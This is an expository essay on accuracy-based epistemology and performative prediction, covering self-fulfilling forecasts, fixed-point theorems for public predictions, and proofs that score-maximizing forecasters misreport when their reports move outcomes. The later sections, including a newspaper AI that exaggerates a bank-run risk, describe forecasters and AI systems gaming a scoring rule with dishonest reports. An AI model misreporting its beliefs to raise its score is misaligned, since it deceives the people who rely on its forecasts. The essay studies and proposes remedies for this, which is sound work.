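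They therefore distinguish between the act of adopting a credence and the state of having it. To judge the act, you ask how accurate you would be if you adopted the credence, including its effects. To judge the state, you hold the facts fixed and ask which credence fits them best. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.3, which makes her chance of promotion 0.7. With the chance held at 0.7, the best state is a credence of 0.7, which has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for her current credence. But if she adopted 0.7, the chance would move to 0.3 and her expected loss would still be 0.37. The best act is to adopt 1/2.

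On their account, someone is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she should prefer another state to the one she is in. The two kinds of evaluation give these verdicts:

| Case | Best credences to adopt, if only accuracy matters | Credences a rational person can have |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Imps (child on the grass) | 0 | 1 |

Once Emily has taken the bribe, all eleven children will be outdoors, so she should recognize that a credence of 1 in all eleven propositions would be the most accurate state. If she moved to that state, the other children would be less likely to come out, and she would lose the benefits of the bribe. But that effect doesn't make her present belief about the child on the grass any more accurate. Konek and Levinstein say that taking the bribe is practically rational if all she wants is accuracy, but that it leaves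 her epistemically irrational. They compare taking the bribe to building the Large Hadron Collider, which may make many people's beliefs more accurate, though people who don't build one are not epistemically irrational.

One objection is that this gives up on accuracy, since it tells Emily to have credences she knows will be less accurate than others she could have had. Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy about birthday presents. You could guarantee that your partner gets what she wants by buying her socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. It would be better to find out what she wants and buy that, even though you might get it wrong. They think good credences must match the world in the right way, just as a good gift must match the recipient's desires in the right way.

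I find the verdict on Emily convincing.

Many readers will agree, but the account relies heavily on the words "in the right way", and accuracy alone does not explain why it should matter how a credence becomes accurate. The account also implies that some people can't be rational at all. If Alice's boss is sure to promote her when her credence is below 1/2 and sure not to otherwise, no credence fits the facts it creates. Konek and Levinstein accept this implication and attribute it to the way the world is.

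### Scoring everything Emily believes

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, argue that Emily's bribe is a bad deal even for someone who cares only about accuracy. (Joyce also defended self-prediction against Levi.) The averages of 10/44 and 1/11 cover only eleven propositions, but Emily's credences in those eleven commit her to opinions about many more. One of these is the proposition that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outdoors or both not. If Emily believes her eyes, the chance that this is true is 1/2, and so is her credence in it. If she takes the bribe, it is certain to be true, but her credence in it is 0.

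Taking the bribe would make her more accurate about some of the other propositions. For example, she would be rightly certain that the first two summerhouse children will both come out, instead of having a credence of 1/4. To take every proposition into account, Joyce and Weatherson start with the 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outdoors. Every proposition about the children corresponds to a set of these descriptions and is true if the set includes the correct one.

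After taking the bribe, Emily is certain that the ten summerhouse children are outdoors and that there is no child on the grass. In fact, all eleven children are outdoors. She is completely wrong about every proposition that is true in one of these two situations and false in the other, and completely right about the rest. Each group contains exactly half of the propositions, so her average Brier loss is 1/2. No coherent set of credences can do worse. If she had followed the evidence, her average loss would have been just under 1/4, so the bribe roughly doubles her inaccuracy. Joyce and Weatherson prove that taking the bribe also makes her less accurate under many other proper scoring rules, provided the rules treat all propositions alike and score a proposition the same way as its negation.

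They warn that this result covers only bribes that require someone to become certain of a false complete description. Bribes that require a smaller change in belief may still be worth accepting. In one of their examples, a woman has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, and both credences match the chances. If she raises the first to 0.91, the second proposition will become certain. Assuming that the propositions are independent, accepting the bribe reduces her expected loss, averaged over every combination of the two, from about 0.15 to about 0.05.

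Emily can also gain by taking a small bribe. If she lowers her credence that there is a child on the grass to 0.4, each of the other children has an 80% chance of coming out. Her expected loss over all the propositions is then about 0.2485, compared with 0.2498 if she believes her eyes, so doubting her eyes is slightly better for accuracy. Scoring every proposition makes the original bribe unattractive, but she can still improve her expected score by taking a smaller one.

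Joyce and Weatherson also reject Berker's general ban on trade-offs. They describe a forecaster, Bojan, who has a credence of 0.4 in rain next week and 0.4 in no rain. His average loss will be (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains, and he could reduce it to 0.25 by moving both credences to 0.5. This would make one of the two credences less accurate, so Berker's principle seems to let Bojan keep them as they are. They think he should make the change. A defender of Berker could answer that Bojan has a different reason to change his credences, since evidence against rain is evidence for no rain, but then the case for coherence would no longer rest on accuracy.

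### What the accuracy arguments assume

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr traces the problem to how epistemic utility theorists calculate expected accuracy. Her main example works like Leap. A reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose your credence is currently 1/2. The usual formula gives certainty of success an expected loss of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Yet you know that if you were certain, you would succeed and your loss would be zero.

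The formula gives 0.5 because it scores certainty even in possible situations where you aren't certain and fall over. Carr calls a rule consequentialist if it scores a credence only in situations where you have it, and nonconsequentialist if it also scores the credence in situations where you don't. Philosophers have used accuracy to argue that credences should be coherent and updated on new evidence in the standard way. Carr shows that these arguments need nonconsequentialist rules. Under a consequentialist rule, you should jump to a credence of 0 or 1 in the handstand example.

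She thinks jumping would be a mistake. You might have good evidence, perhaps from watching yourself or from a brain scan, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in these situations. The teacher's information is evenly balanced between success and failure, so a balanced credence should at least be permissible. And it would be odd for the same evidence to support certainty that you will succeed and certainty that you will fail, but no credence in between.

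Carr therefore keeps the nonconsequentialist rules and gives up the idea that rational belief is a matter of pursuing accuracy. The rules measure how close a set of numbers is to the truth in situations where nobody has those numbers as credences, and she admits that it is puzzling why a believer should care about that. Konek and Levinstein can answer that a measure of a belief's fit with the world should ignore the belief's effects.

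Their answer works less well for the handstand than for Imps. They allow any credence in Leap, so they can't criticize someone who jumps from 1/2 to certainty without new evidence. Carr makes a related objection to Joyce, who had suggested approving of the act of adopting a credence while criticizing the resulting state. Certainty about the handstand is coherent and accurate, so the only thing left to criticize is the jump, which someone pursuing accuracy should make.

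Michael Caie drew the opposite conclusion in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), arguing that the pursuit of accuracy can require incoherent credences. In Carr's version of his argument, you will do the handstand if your credence in success is at most 1/2, and fail if it is higher. The best coherent choice is 1/2 for success and 1/2 for failure. You then succeed, with a loss of 0.25 on each credence. But you would also succeed with credences of 1/2 for success and 0 for failure, and your total loss would be half as large because your credence in failure would be exactly right.

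Carr takes this as a reason to reject the pursuit of accuracy, but one can also take it as a surprising fact about rationality. Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, says that such results might be discoveries, just as a successful ethical theory might correct some of our moral intuitions. His own worry is that working out which credences would be most accurate requires a person to consider how the facts depend on her credences, and she often lacks the concepts to do so. He argues that in many such cases the view permits every credence, forbids every credence or gives no verdict, even though some credences are plainly more reasonable than others.

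### Publishing the number

Suppose Emily writes forecasts for a newspaper, and the summerhouse children read the newspaper instead of her mind. Each comes out with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is now the probability she prints for the child on the grass. Her employer pays her the average Brier score on the eleven propositions. She can improve her score from −10/44 to −1/11 by printing 0 for the child on the grass and 1 for each of the others, while still believing that the child is on the grass.

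Emily's beliefs are now all accurate, since she has a credence of 1 in the child on the grass and, having seen what she printed, a credence of 1 in each of the others. She has told one lie and scored higher for it. Konek and Levinstein's distinction rules out changing her belief to gain a higher score, but it does not by itself rule out misreporting that belief. Printing a number is an act, and they judge acts by what they cause. If Emily cares only about her score, their theory implies that she should print the lie.

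Konek and Levinstein are less sure that there is a single act of adopting a particular credence. They imagine that Emily has two mental switches. Either would give her a credence of 0, but only one would bring the children out. Someone evaluating her act would need to know which switch she used.

Joyce and Weatherson's reply does not help an employer who scores only a list of questions, a practice they say is common in meteorology. They object to this practice for a separate reason, which is that it can score a forecaster who expected a storm worse than one who did not. Suppose one forecaster expects a single storm, with a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance of arriving on Thursday, and another expects no rain all week. If the storm comes on Thursday, the first forecaster's total loss is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, and the second's is only 1. Emily's employer could ask for a probability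 for each of the 2,048 combinations of children and score them all. Printing 0 would then cost her money, but printing 0.4 would still pay slightly better than the truth. Caie's incoherent pair is easier to deal with, since the employer can ask for one number and work out the other.

The detective in Anscombe's story would face the same temptation if her client paid her for every line of the record that matched the basket. She could earn the full fee by writing "butter" and swapping the man's margarine for butter while he wasn't looking. Her record would be accurate, but only because she had changed the basket to match it, as a shopper does with a shopping list.

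A forecaster could refuse to work this way and instead apply Konek and Levinstein's test for states to its reports. It would take the chances that follow from its current report as given and check whether another number would fit them better. That would be selection by score, and Emily would then print 1 for the child on the grass and 1/2 for each of the others. But the payment scheme gives her no reason to adopt the test, so her employer would need another way to ensure it is followed, perhaps by hiring a forecaster who won't print what she doesn't believe.

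In Leap, suppose Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals the probability his coach announces. The coach can honestly announce any number, because it will be correct once Bob has heard it. Under the Brier score, his best choices are 0 and 1, which both earn a perfect score. A coach who wants Bob to survive will announce 1, but one who cares only about being honest and accurate could just as well announce 0.

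## Fixed-point proofs that a published forecast can be correct

Bob's coach can announce any number and be right. In the first half of the twentieth century, social scientists worried about the opposite problem, that a forecaster might have no correct number to publish.

### Forecasts that people react to

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome being predicted (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Forecasts of natural events did not have this problem.

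In a standard example of a self-defeating forecast, an economist foresees a glut of wheat and predicts a low price. Growers believe the prediction and plant something else, so there is no glut and the price may even rise. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the reverse case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a bank run. Depositors who expect others to withdraw their money withdraw their own, and the bank fails because people expected it to. The philosopher Karl Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect".

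Correcting the forecast for the growers' reaction leads to an infinite regress. If the economist predicts a somewhat higher price because growers will cut back, they will react to the new number too, so it will need another correction, and so will the next one. According to Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, this regress originally led people to believe that correct public forecasts might be impossible.

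### A line that has to cross the diagonal

Two papers published in 1954 showed that a forecast can be correct even when publishing it affects the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered elections.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished between a private forecast, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, and a public one. To isolate the effect of publication, they assumed that a correct private forecast was possible. They reasoned that someone who can predict prices in private must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and can therefore work out how people would react to a published number. Each number p that the forecaster might publish then leads to a definite result f(p). The published forecast is correct if f(p) = p, so the question is whether f has such a fixed point.

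The theorem requires the quantity to have a lowest and a highest possible value, as a vote share does. It also requires the response function f to be continuous, which means that a slight change in the published number never makes the result jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof as a drawing exercise. You draw a square with the possible forecasts along the bottom and the possible results up the side, and add the diagonal on which forecast and result are equal. Then you draw a line from the left edge to the right edge, showing the result that follows each forecast. The line starts on or above the diagonal, because no result is lower than the lowest possible forecast, and ends on or below it, because no result is higher than the highest. Unless you lift the pencil or leave the square, the line must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at any point where it does will come true.

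For a single quantity, this is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. The 1954 papers used a more general result by L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers several quantities at once. If a continuous rule assigns to every point of a solid box a point of the same box, it assigns at least one point to itself. The possible prices of wheat, barley and oats, each with an upper and a lower limit, form such a box. Some set of three published prices will therefore come true together, even if each published price affects all three markets.

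Simon was interested in bandwagon effects, where voters flock to the candidate who is ahead, and underdog effects, where they desert her. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each point above 50 in a published forecast costs her half a point, perhaps because her supporters become complacent, and forecasts of 50 or less have no effect. A pollster who publishes 52 has made a perfect private forecast and a wrong public one, since the candidate gets 51. In general, publishing a number p above 50 gives her

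52 − (p − 50)/2.

This equals p when p is 77/1.5, or about 51.33. If the pollster publishes 51.33, the candidate loses two-thirds of a point and ends up with 51.33. The forecast is also honest, because a pollster who knows how voters respond will believe it once it is published.

The argument also works if p is a probability, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Alice's chance of promotion was 1 − x when her credence was x, so the two were equal when x was 1/2.

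### Finding the crossing

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but does not identify it. In the election example, repeated correction converges on it. Publishing 52 would yield 51, publishing 51 would yield 51.5, and publishing 51.5 would yield 51.25, with each step halving the remaining distance to 51.33.

The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the theorem relied on this kind of convergence. In a 1963 article in *Philosophy of Science*, he argued that a correct public forecast is possible as long as the sequence of corrections approaches some value, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that this was a tempting mistake.

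A small change to the election example shows why. Suppose each point above 50 in the published forecast lowers the candidate's share of the vote by 1.5 points. Publishing 52 then gives her 49, and publishing 49 gives her 52. Repeated corrections alternate between these two forecasts forever, and in a two-way race each one predicts the wrong winner. A forecast of 50.8 would still come true, because it lowers her share by 1.2 points, from 52 to 50.8. The line crosses the diagonal at that point whether or not repeated corrections lead there.

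A pollster who knows the response function can solve for 50.8 directly. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this requires a great deal of knowledge. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know every equation that describes the market, including the one for how much suppliers will believe the forecast. The correct forecast changes with their degree of trust. If voters in the first version of the election were more sceptical of polls, so that each point lowered the candidate's result by only a quarter of a point, publishing 51.33 would give her 51.67, and the correct forecast would be 51.6. Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never learn the correct number even if it exists.

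A pollster who doesn't know the response function might learn by publishing forecasts and watching what happens, but whether this works depends on stability. Devletoglou (1961) studied this subject in *Correct Public Prediction and the Stability of Equilibrium*, and Kurt Rothschild followed in 1964 with a model of farm prices in which supply responds to price with a delay. By Palacio-Vera's account, Rothschild found that the price settled down in ever smaller swings when public forecasts were perfect, but never reached equilibrium when they were imperfect. Trial and error works when the result always moves by less than a fixed fraction of any change in the published number. There is then only one fixed point, and the corrections converge on it, though Oesterheld and colleagues show that it need not be the report with the best expected score.

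### When the response jumps

Now suppose the candidate's volunteers go home if a forecast puts her above 51%. She gets 52% of the vote after any forecast of 51% or less, and 49% after any higher one. No forecast can be correct, because the graph of her result against the forecast jumps from 52% down to 49% and never meets the diagonal, where the two are equal.

Only a downward jump can keep the line from meeting the diagonal. If a bandwagon effect makes the candidate's share jump upward at some forecast, the line may skip over the diagonal on its way up, but it must still end at or below the diagonal, so it has to meet it somewhere after the jump. Self-defeating forecasts can rule out a correct forecast, but only if the line jumps from above the diagonal to below it.

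Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, collects arguments that jumps are common. The sociologist Richard Henshel pointed out that shops charge $39.99 because they expect many customers to balk at $40. If the shops are right, demand drops suddenly at that price. Henshel suspected that the 1954 theorem, though logically valid, might apply to no real cases. Harel concludes more cautiously that without continuity the theorem no longer guarantees a correct forecast, but there may still be one, so each case has to be examined separately. This seems right to me, since a jump at $40 doesn't prevent a forecast of $25 from being correct.

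Forecasters can get around some jumps by randomizing. In the example with the volunteers, a pollster covering many similar races could publish 51 about two-thirds of the time and 51.01 the rest of the time. The result would be 52 when the forecast was 51 and 49 when it was 51.01. The results would average 51, within a hundredth of a point of the average forecast. Each forecast would still be wrong by a point or more, but a reader would notice a problem only by separating the 51s from the 51.01s.

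Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a general result of this kind. It holds for any response to the forecast, even a discontinuous one, as long as the outcomes are bounded. The paper also gives forecasters a method, which starts from existing algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to forecasts is no harder to predict than such an opponent. The forecaster runs the algorithm on n real cases, such as patients whose predicted risk of heart disease affects their treatment. For each new patient, the forecaster picks one of those n rounds at random and applies the forecasting rule the algorithm used in that round. With suitable algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

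This is less than Grunberg and Modigliani wanted, because it makes a long record of forecasts correct on average and they wanted a single forecast to come true. Perdomo also shows that a calibrated record can be nearly worthless, explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Bob's coach, for example, could announce 1/2 before every jump and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell the successes from the failures. (Another way to deal with jumps is to publish a conditional forecast, with a separate probability for each action that readers might take.)

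### Whole votes and round numbers

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's election proof on the grounds that vote shares are not continuous. Harel gives the example of a town with ten voters, where a candidate can get 50% or 60% of the vote but not 55%.

Suppose a candidate gets six votes if the forecast is five or fewer, and five votes if it is six or more. Then no forecast is correct. A straight line between the results for forecasts of five and six would cross the diagonal, where votes equal the forecast, at five and a half votes, which nobody can receive.

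Aubert was right that Brouwer's theorem doesn't strictly apply, but this matters little in a large electorate. If changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than k votes, some forecast must be within (k + 1)/2 votes of the result it produces. In the ten-voter town, k is 1 and the best forecast misses by one vote, which is a serious error there but would be negligible in a national election.

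Audun Øfsti and Dag Østerberg raised a more awkward problem in the same year: voters read forecasts as round numbers. Suppose the newspaper in the original election example prints whole percentages. If it prints 51, the candidate gets 51.5, which rounds up to 52, and if it prints 52, she gets 51. The newspaper can't print a correct whole number, however many people vote, though printing 51 puts it off by at most half a point.

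Simon returned to the subject in 1997, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow wrote to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was replying to the economist Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed his book and thought this criticism of Simon missed the point.

Barrow's objection is much weaker against forecasts of probabilities, where it depends on whether the probability jumps. Alice's boss either promotes her or doesn't, but the chance that he will promote her can still vary smoothly with her credence.

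### Markets in which prices carry information

Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, describe Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem as an early answer to a question that economists later asked about rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's expectations agree with what the correct economic theory would predict. But Grunberg and Modigliani did not explicitly model how markets set prices. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

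Trouble can arise because traders learn from prices. Suppose households know whether the coming winter will be cold, but road hauliers don't. Households buy more fuel before a cold winter. If hauliers knew a mild winter was coming, they would buy more fuel, because the roads stay open. As long as they don't know, they buy the same amount every year, and fuel costs $110 before a cold winter and $90 before a mild one.

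A forecaster notices the pattern and publishes it. The hauliers now buy less fuel at $110 and more at $90. If this exactly offsets what the households do, fuel costs $100 every year and the published claim is false. So the forecaster announces that the winter can't be inferred from the price. The hauliers go back to buying the same amount every year, the two prices reappear, and the new announcement is false too.

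The example depends on a discontinuity in what prices reveal. Two prices that differ by a cent reveal the winter as clearly as two that differ by $20, but two identical prices reveal nothing. The hauliers must also offset the households exactly. If they brought the prices to $101 and $99 instead, the forecaster could publish those two numbers and be right. Allen and Jordan review results showing that an equilibrium with correct expectations exists in almost all smooth economies that meet some further conditions. Failures like the one in the fuel market are therefore possible, but a small change to the economy can remove them.

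### Which reactions count

Buck's 1963 article also started a dispute about what makes a forecast "reflexive". For Buck, a forecast is reflexive only if its truth depends on whether it is published, publication works by changing what people believe, people believe the forecast and act on it, and something about the publication or its effects is abnormal or unexpected. Adolf Grünbaum, in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), welcomed the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions. But they disagreed about whether only human beings can make a forecast reflexive, and Buck described their debate as "a polite exercise of talking past each other".

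Later philosophers mostly preferred a simpler definition, under which a forecast is reflexive if the way it was published helped make it true or false. In 2011, Matthew Kopec weakened this to require only that publication change the probability of the event, which is the condition for a forecast to be performative. Harel thinks the simpler definition covers too much. He imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in open journals in his field, publishes the prediction in one of those journals, and is right only because his own paper raises the total. The prediction would have come true even if nobody had believed or read it.

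The fixed-point argument works whether or not anyone read the paper. It requires only that each possible forecast have a result, and the scholar can allow for his own paper by adding one.

Whether such a response function exists matters more. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist correctly calculates that no existing technology can stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth in 100 days. An engineer reads the forecast and invents something that can. Harel argues that nobody can predict truly creative reactions, so the physicist has no f to work with. He admits that creativity makes forecasting hard even when nobody publishes a forecast. A physicist who reports a probability is better off than one who has to say yes or no, because she can assign some probability to an invention she can't describe.

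### More than one correct forecast

The chance of a bank run was 0.2 if the central bank's forecaster announced a low probability and 0.9 if she announced a high one. If her low announcement is 0.2 and her high one is 0.9, both are correct. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 for any announcement up to 0.4, then rises by 0.02 for each additional 0.01 announced until it levels off at 0.9. There is then a third correct announcement, or fixed point, at 0.6. She would be unlikely to find it by trial and error, because announcing 0.62 produces a chance of 0.64, and further corrections move her away from 0.6 until she reaches 0.9.

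Palacio-Vera traces this sort of multiplicity to how people respond to one another. In his model, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who fear a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers choosing between two roads. A group of only trackers has a continuum of equilibria, and any forecast comes true if everyone fully believes it, much as with the coach's announcements to Bob. This holds even where no correct private forecast is possible, because there may be nothing definite to predict until someone makes an announcement.

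The trackers have to believe the forecast fully, though. Palacio-Vera describes a forecaster who announces that 7/8 of a group will cooperate, knowing that the actual proportion will be half of whatever she announces. Her public forecast is wrong because only 7/16 cooperate, as she privately forecast.

When several forecasts would be correct if published, the aim of publishing a correct one isn't enough to determine which to publish. The central bank's forecaster might announce 0.2 because she doesn't want a run, which would be an outcome preference. Her employer might have made the choice by telling her always to publish the lowest correct number. Or she might start from last month's forecast and correct it until it stops changing. From a starting point of 0.5 she would end up at 0.2, and from 0.7 at 0.9, so her starting point would determine whether a run was likely, perhaps without anyone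 realizing there had been a choice.

The 1954 work addressed whether a correct public forecast exists, but left open whether a forecaster would have any reason to give it. If the central bank paid its forecaster by the Brier score, her expected scores for the three correct forecasts would be −0.16 for announcing 0.2, −0.24 for 0.6 and −0.09 for 0.9. She would be paid most for announcing 0.9, which also makes a run most likely.

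## Proofs about reports that move the outcome

No incorrect number would have given the central bank's forecaster a better expected score than 0.9. Announcing a slightly different number would not have changed the chance of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it is unusual for an accurate report to score best in this way. If small changes to a report shift the chance of the event, the report with the best expected score is nearly always inaccurate, unless it is 0 or 1.

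Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the response function f and accounts for the report's effect on the event when maximizing its expected score. The report it chooses is performatively optimal. A report is performatively stable if it maximizes the expected score when the outcome distribution it produces is held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because a reader can rely on a number that is still correct after publication.

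Both terms come from machine learning, where a model's predictions can change the data that its developers later judge it on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of that field, notes that an optimal model need not be stable. For probability forecasts, this means the report with the best expected score need not be honest.

### A restaurant that might close

Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a new restaurant will close within a year. Customers and suppliers read the forecast, so if the newspaper prints p, the chance of closure becomes

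f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3).

Adding ten percentage points to the forecast adds three to the chance. The only fixed point is 0.3.

The expected Brier score is still minus the squared gap between the report and the chance, minus the unpredictability term, but the chance is now f(p). The newspaper's forecaster faces these options:

| Report | Chance of closure | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected score |
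|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.011 | 0.190 | −0.201 |
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.044 | 0.166 | −0.210 |

The best report is 0.15, which understates the danger by more than ten points but makes closure less likely and therefore easier to predict. The forecaster gives up 0.011 in accuracy and gains 0.020 in predictability.

The misreport gets worse as the report's influence grows. If the slope of f is 0.5 instead of 0.3, lowering the report always improves the expected score, so the best report is 0. The newspaper then says that closure is impossible, although the restaurant has a 15% chance of closing. The expected score is −0.15, compared with −0.21 for the truthful report.

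### The derivation

If the forecaster in the original example reports 0.29 instead of 0.30, the chance of closure falls to 0.297. The unpredictability term shrinks by about 0.0012, while the squared gap between the report and the true chance is only 0.007², or about 0.00005. A small departure from honesty adds little to the penalty because the Brier score squares the error, but the gain from a more predictable event is proportional to the size of the departure.

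The same reasoning works for any smooth, strictly proper rule. Write g(p) for the slope of the tangent to the rule's convex curve G at the report p. If the event has probability q, the expected score is

G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Now replace q with f(p), since the report affects the probability. Differentiating with respect to p gives

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, this must be zero, which means that

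p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the report's influence on the event, and g(p) is the forecaster's stake, or how much more it scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. The derivative g′(p) measures how heavily the rule penalizes small misreports. For the Brier score, g(p) is 2p − 1 and g′(p) is 2, so the error is f′(p)(p − 1/2). At a report of 0.15 with an influence of 0.3, the error is 0.3 × (−0.35) = −0.105, which matches the table.

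The forecaster who bought tickets on rain already had a stake in the weather. A report of 0.3 left it 40 cents worse off in rain than on a dry day, because its three tickets paid only 60 cents towards the dollar it owed if it rained. If giving up a ticket makes rain less likely, the forecaster has a reason to do so even when the ticket is worth slightly more than its price, because it is then less likely to owe the dollar.

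The optimal report is more extreme than the chance it produces when the forecast is self-fulfilling, and less extreme when it is self-defeating. When Alice's chance of promotion was 1 − x/2, the fixed point was 2/3, but a credence of 5/8 had a lower expected loss. Her influence was −1/2, so the formula gives an error of −1/2 × 1/8 = −1/16. This is correct, since a credence of 5/8 produces a chance of 11/16, and 5/8 − 11/16 = −1/16.

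### How rare honest optima are

If an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal, the left side of the formula is zero, so either f′(p) or g(p) must be zero. For the central bank's forecaster, f′(p) was zero because her influence had run out at 0.9. Under the Brier score, g(p) is zero only at p = 1/2, where the forecaster scores the same whether or not the event happens.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such coincidences have probability zero if f is drawn at random from a suitable distribution over smooth functions. Roughly, the distribution must not concentrate on any particular combination of value and slope. Their example is a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random smooth curves.

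We can infer little from this result about how often real forecasts are honest. A distribution of this kind gives probability zero to cases where the report has no influence on the outcome, but weather forecasts have no influence on the weather, or almost none. The theorem also doesn't cover reports of exactly 0 or 1, which can be both honest and optimal, as they are for Bob's coach, who gets a perfect score for either.

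Another of their results holds without any assumption about which worlds are likely. For every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world in which that probability is the only fixed point and some other report has a higher expected score. The proof starts from the coach's situation, where f(p) = p and every report is honest. Because G is strictly convex, some honest report has a higher expected score than the original probability. The proof then changes f slightly to pull the chance towards the original probability, which becomes the only fixed point. The higher-scoring report is no longer honest, but it is close enough to correct that it still scores better than the fixed point.

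A forecaster can gain by reporting dishonestly even when the honest report is 1/2, where the Brier score is the same whether or not the event happens. Suppose reporting p makes the chance of the event f(p) = 0.5 + 0.95(p − 0.5). The only honest report is then 0.5, with an expected score of −0.25. Reporting 0 produces a chance of 0.025 and an expected score of −0.025. A small step away from 0.5 also raises the expected score, because the report has a large enough effect on the chance.

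### A newspaper and a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. Under the Brier score, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09, and an honest forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24. (Under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecast between two others scores worse than at least one of them, because G is convex.)

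If the system could only choose among honest forecasts, the Brier score would leave it indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. But it can lower its expected loss by exaggerating, and its optimal forecast is that a run is certain. That report makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. The best report at the low end is about 0.03, which makes the probability of a run about 8% and the expected loss 0.078.

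The tie breaks this way because depositors respond more to a change in the forecast near 1 than near 0. Raising the forecast from 0.9 to 1 adds 4.6 points to the chance of a run, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 removes only 1.9. If the sizes of these responses were reversed, the same system would report a probability of 0. The system selects its report for the effects the report will have, but it doesn't prefer either outcome.

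A bank run is still likely under the log score. Reporting 1 would now risk an infinite penalty, since there would still be a 5% chance of no run. The best report is about 0.97, which makes a run about 94% likely.

### How large the error can be

The derivation also bounds the error in an optimal report. If the chance never moves by more than L times the change in the report, the error is at most L times the largest value of |g(p)/g′(p)|. This bound is L/2 for the Brier score and about 0.22L for the log score.

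These limits keep the error small when the report has little influence. If moving the report by ten points moves the chance by only a tenth of a point, L is 0.01 and a Brier-scored forecaster will be off by at most half a percentage point. With an L of 0.3, as in the restaurant example, the error can reach 15 points. This happens if the only honest report is about 0.21, because the forecaster then reports 0 and the event has a 15% chance. Under the log score, the restaurant's forecaster would report about 0.205 and the chance would be about 0.27, so the error would be six or seven points, compared with more than ten under the Brier score.

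A report can be nearly correct and still be far from the honest one. If the slope in the restaurant example were 0.9, the forecaster would report 0 instead of the honest 30%, and the chance of closure would be only 3%. The error is small because the chance of closure follows the forecast so closely. For L below 1, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under the Brier score the report is at most L/(2 − 2L) from the fixed point. This bound is about 0.21 when L is 0.3, but it is too large to be useful when L is close to 1.

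No choice of rule fixes this. For every strictly proper rule, they construct worlds with L just below 1 in which the optimal report differs from the only fixed point by almost 1. Under the Brier score, for example, suppose the restaurant's chance of closure is 0.024 after a report of 0, rises by 0.97 for each unit added to the report, and levels off at 0.8. The only honest report is 0.8, which has an expected loss of 0.16, while reporting 0 has an expected loss of 0.024. The forecaster will therefore report 0, and the chance of closure will be 0.024 instead of the 0.8 that would have followed an honest forecast.

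*Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes stable points as good approximations of optimal ones under certain assumptions. In these examples, they are good approximations only if the report has little influence.

### Rules that make honesty nearly optimal

The error depends on g(p)/g′(p), so an employer might look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. Such rules exist when there are two outcomes. If the slope of the curve is g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every report, and the error is at most L/K. The employer can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a large enough K.

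In the restaurant example, setting K to 30 produces a report of about 0.314 and a chance of about 0.304. The error is now one percentage point in the opposite direction. Under this rule a forecaster always scores better if the event happens, so the forecaster slightly overstates the chance of closure.

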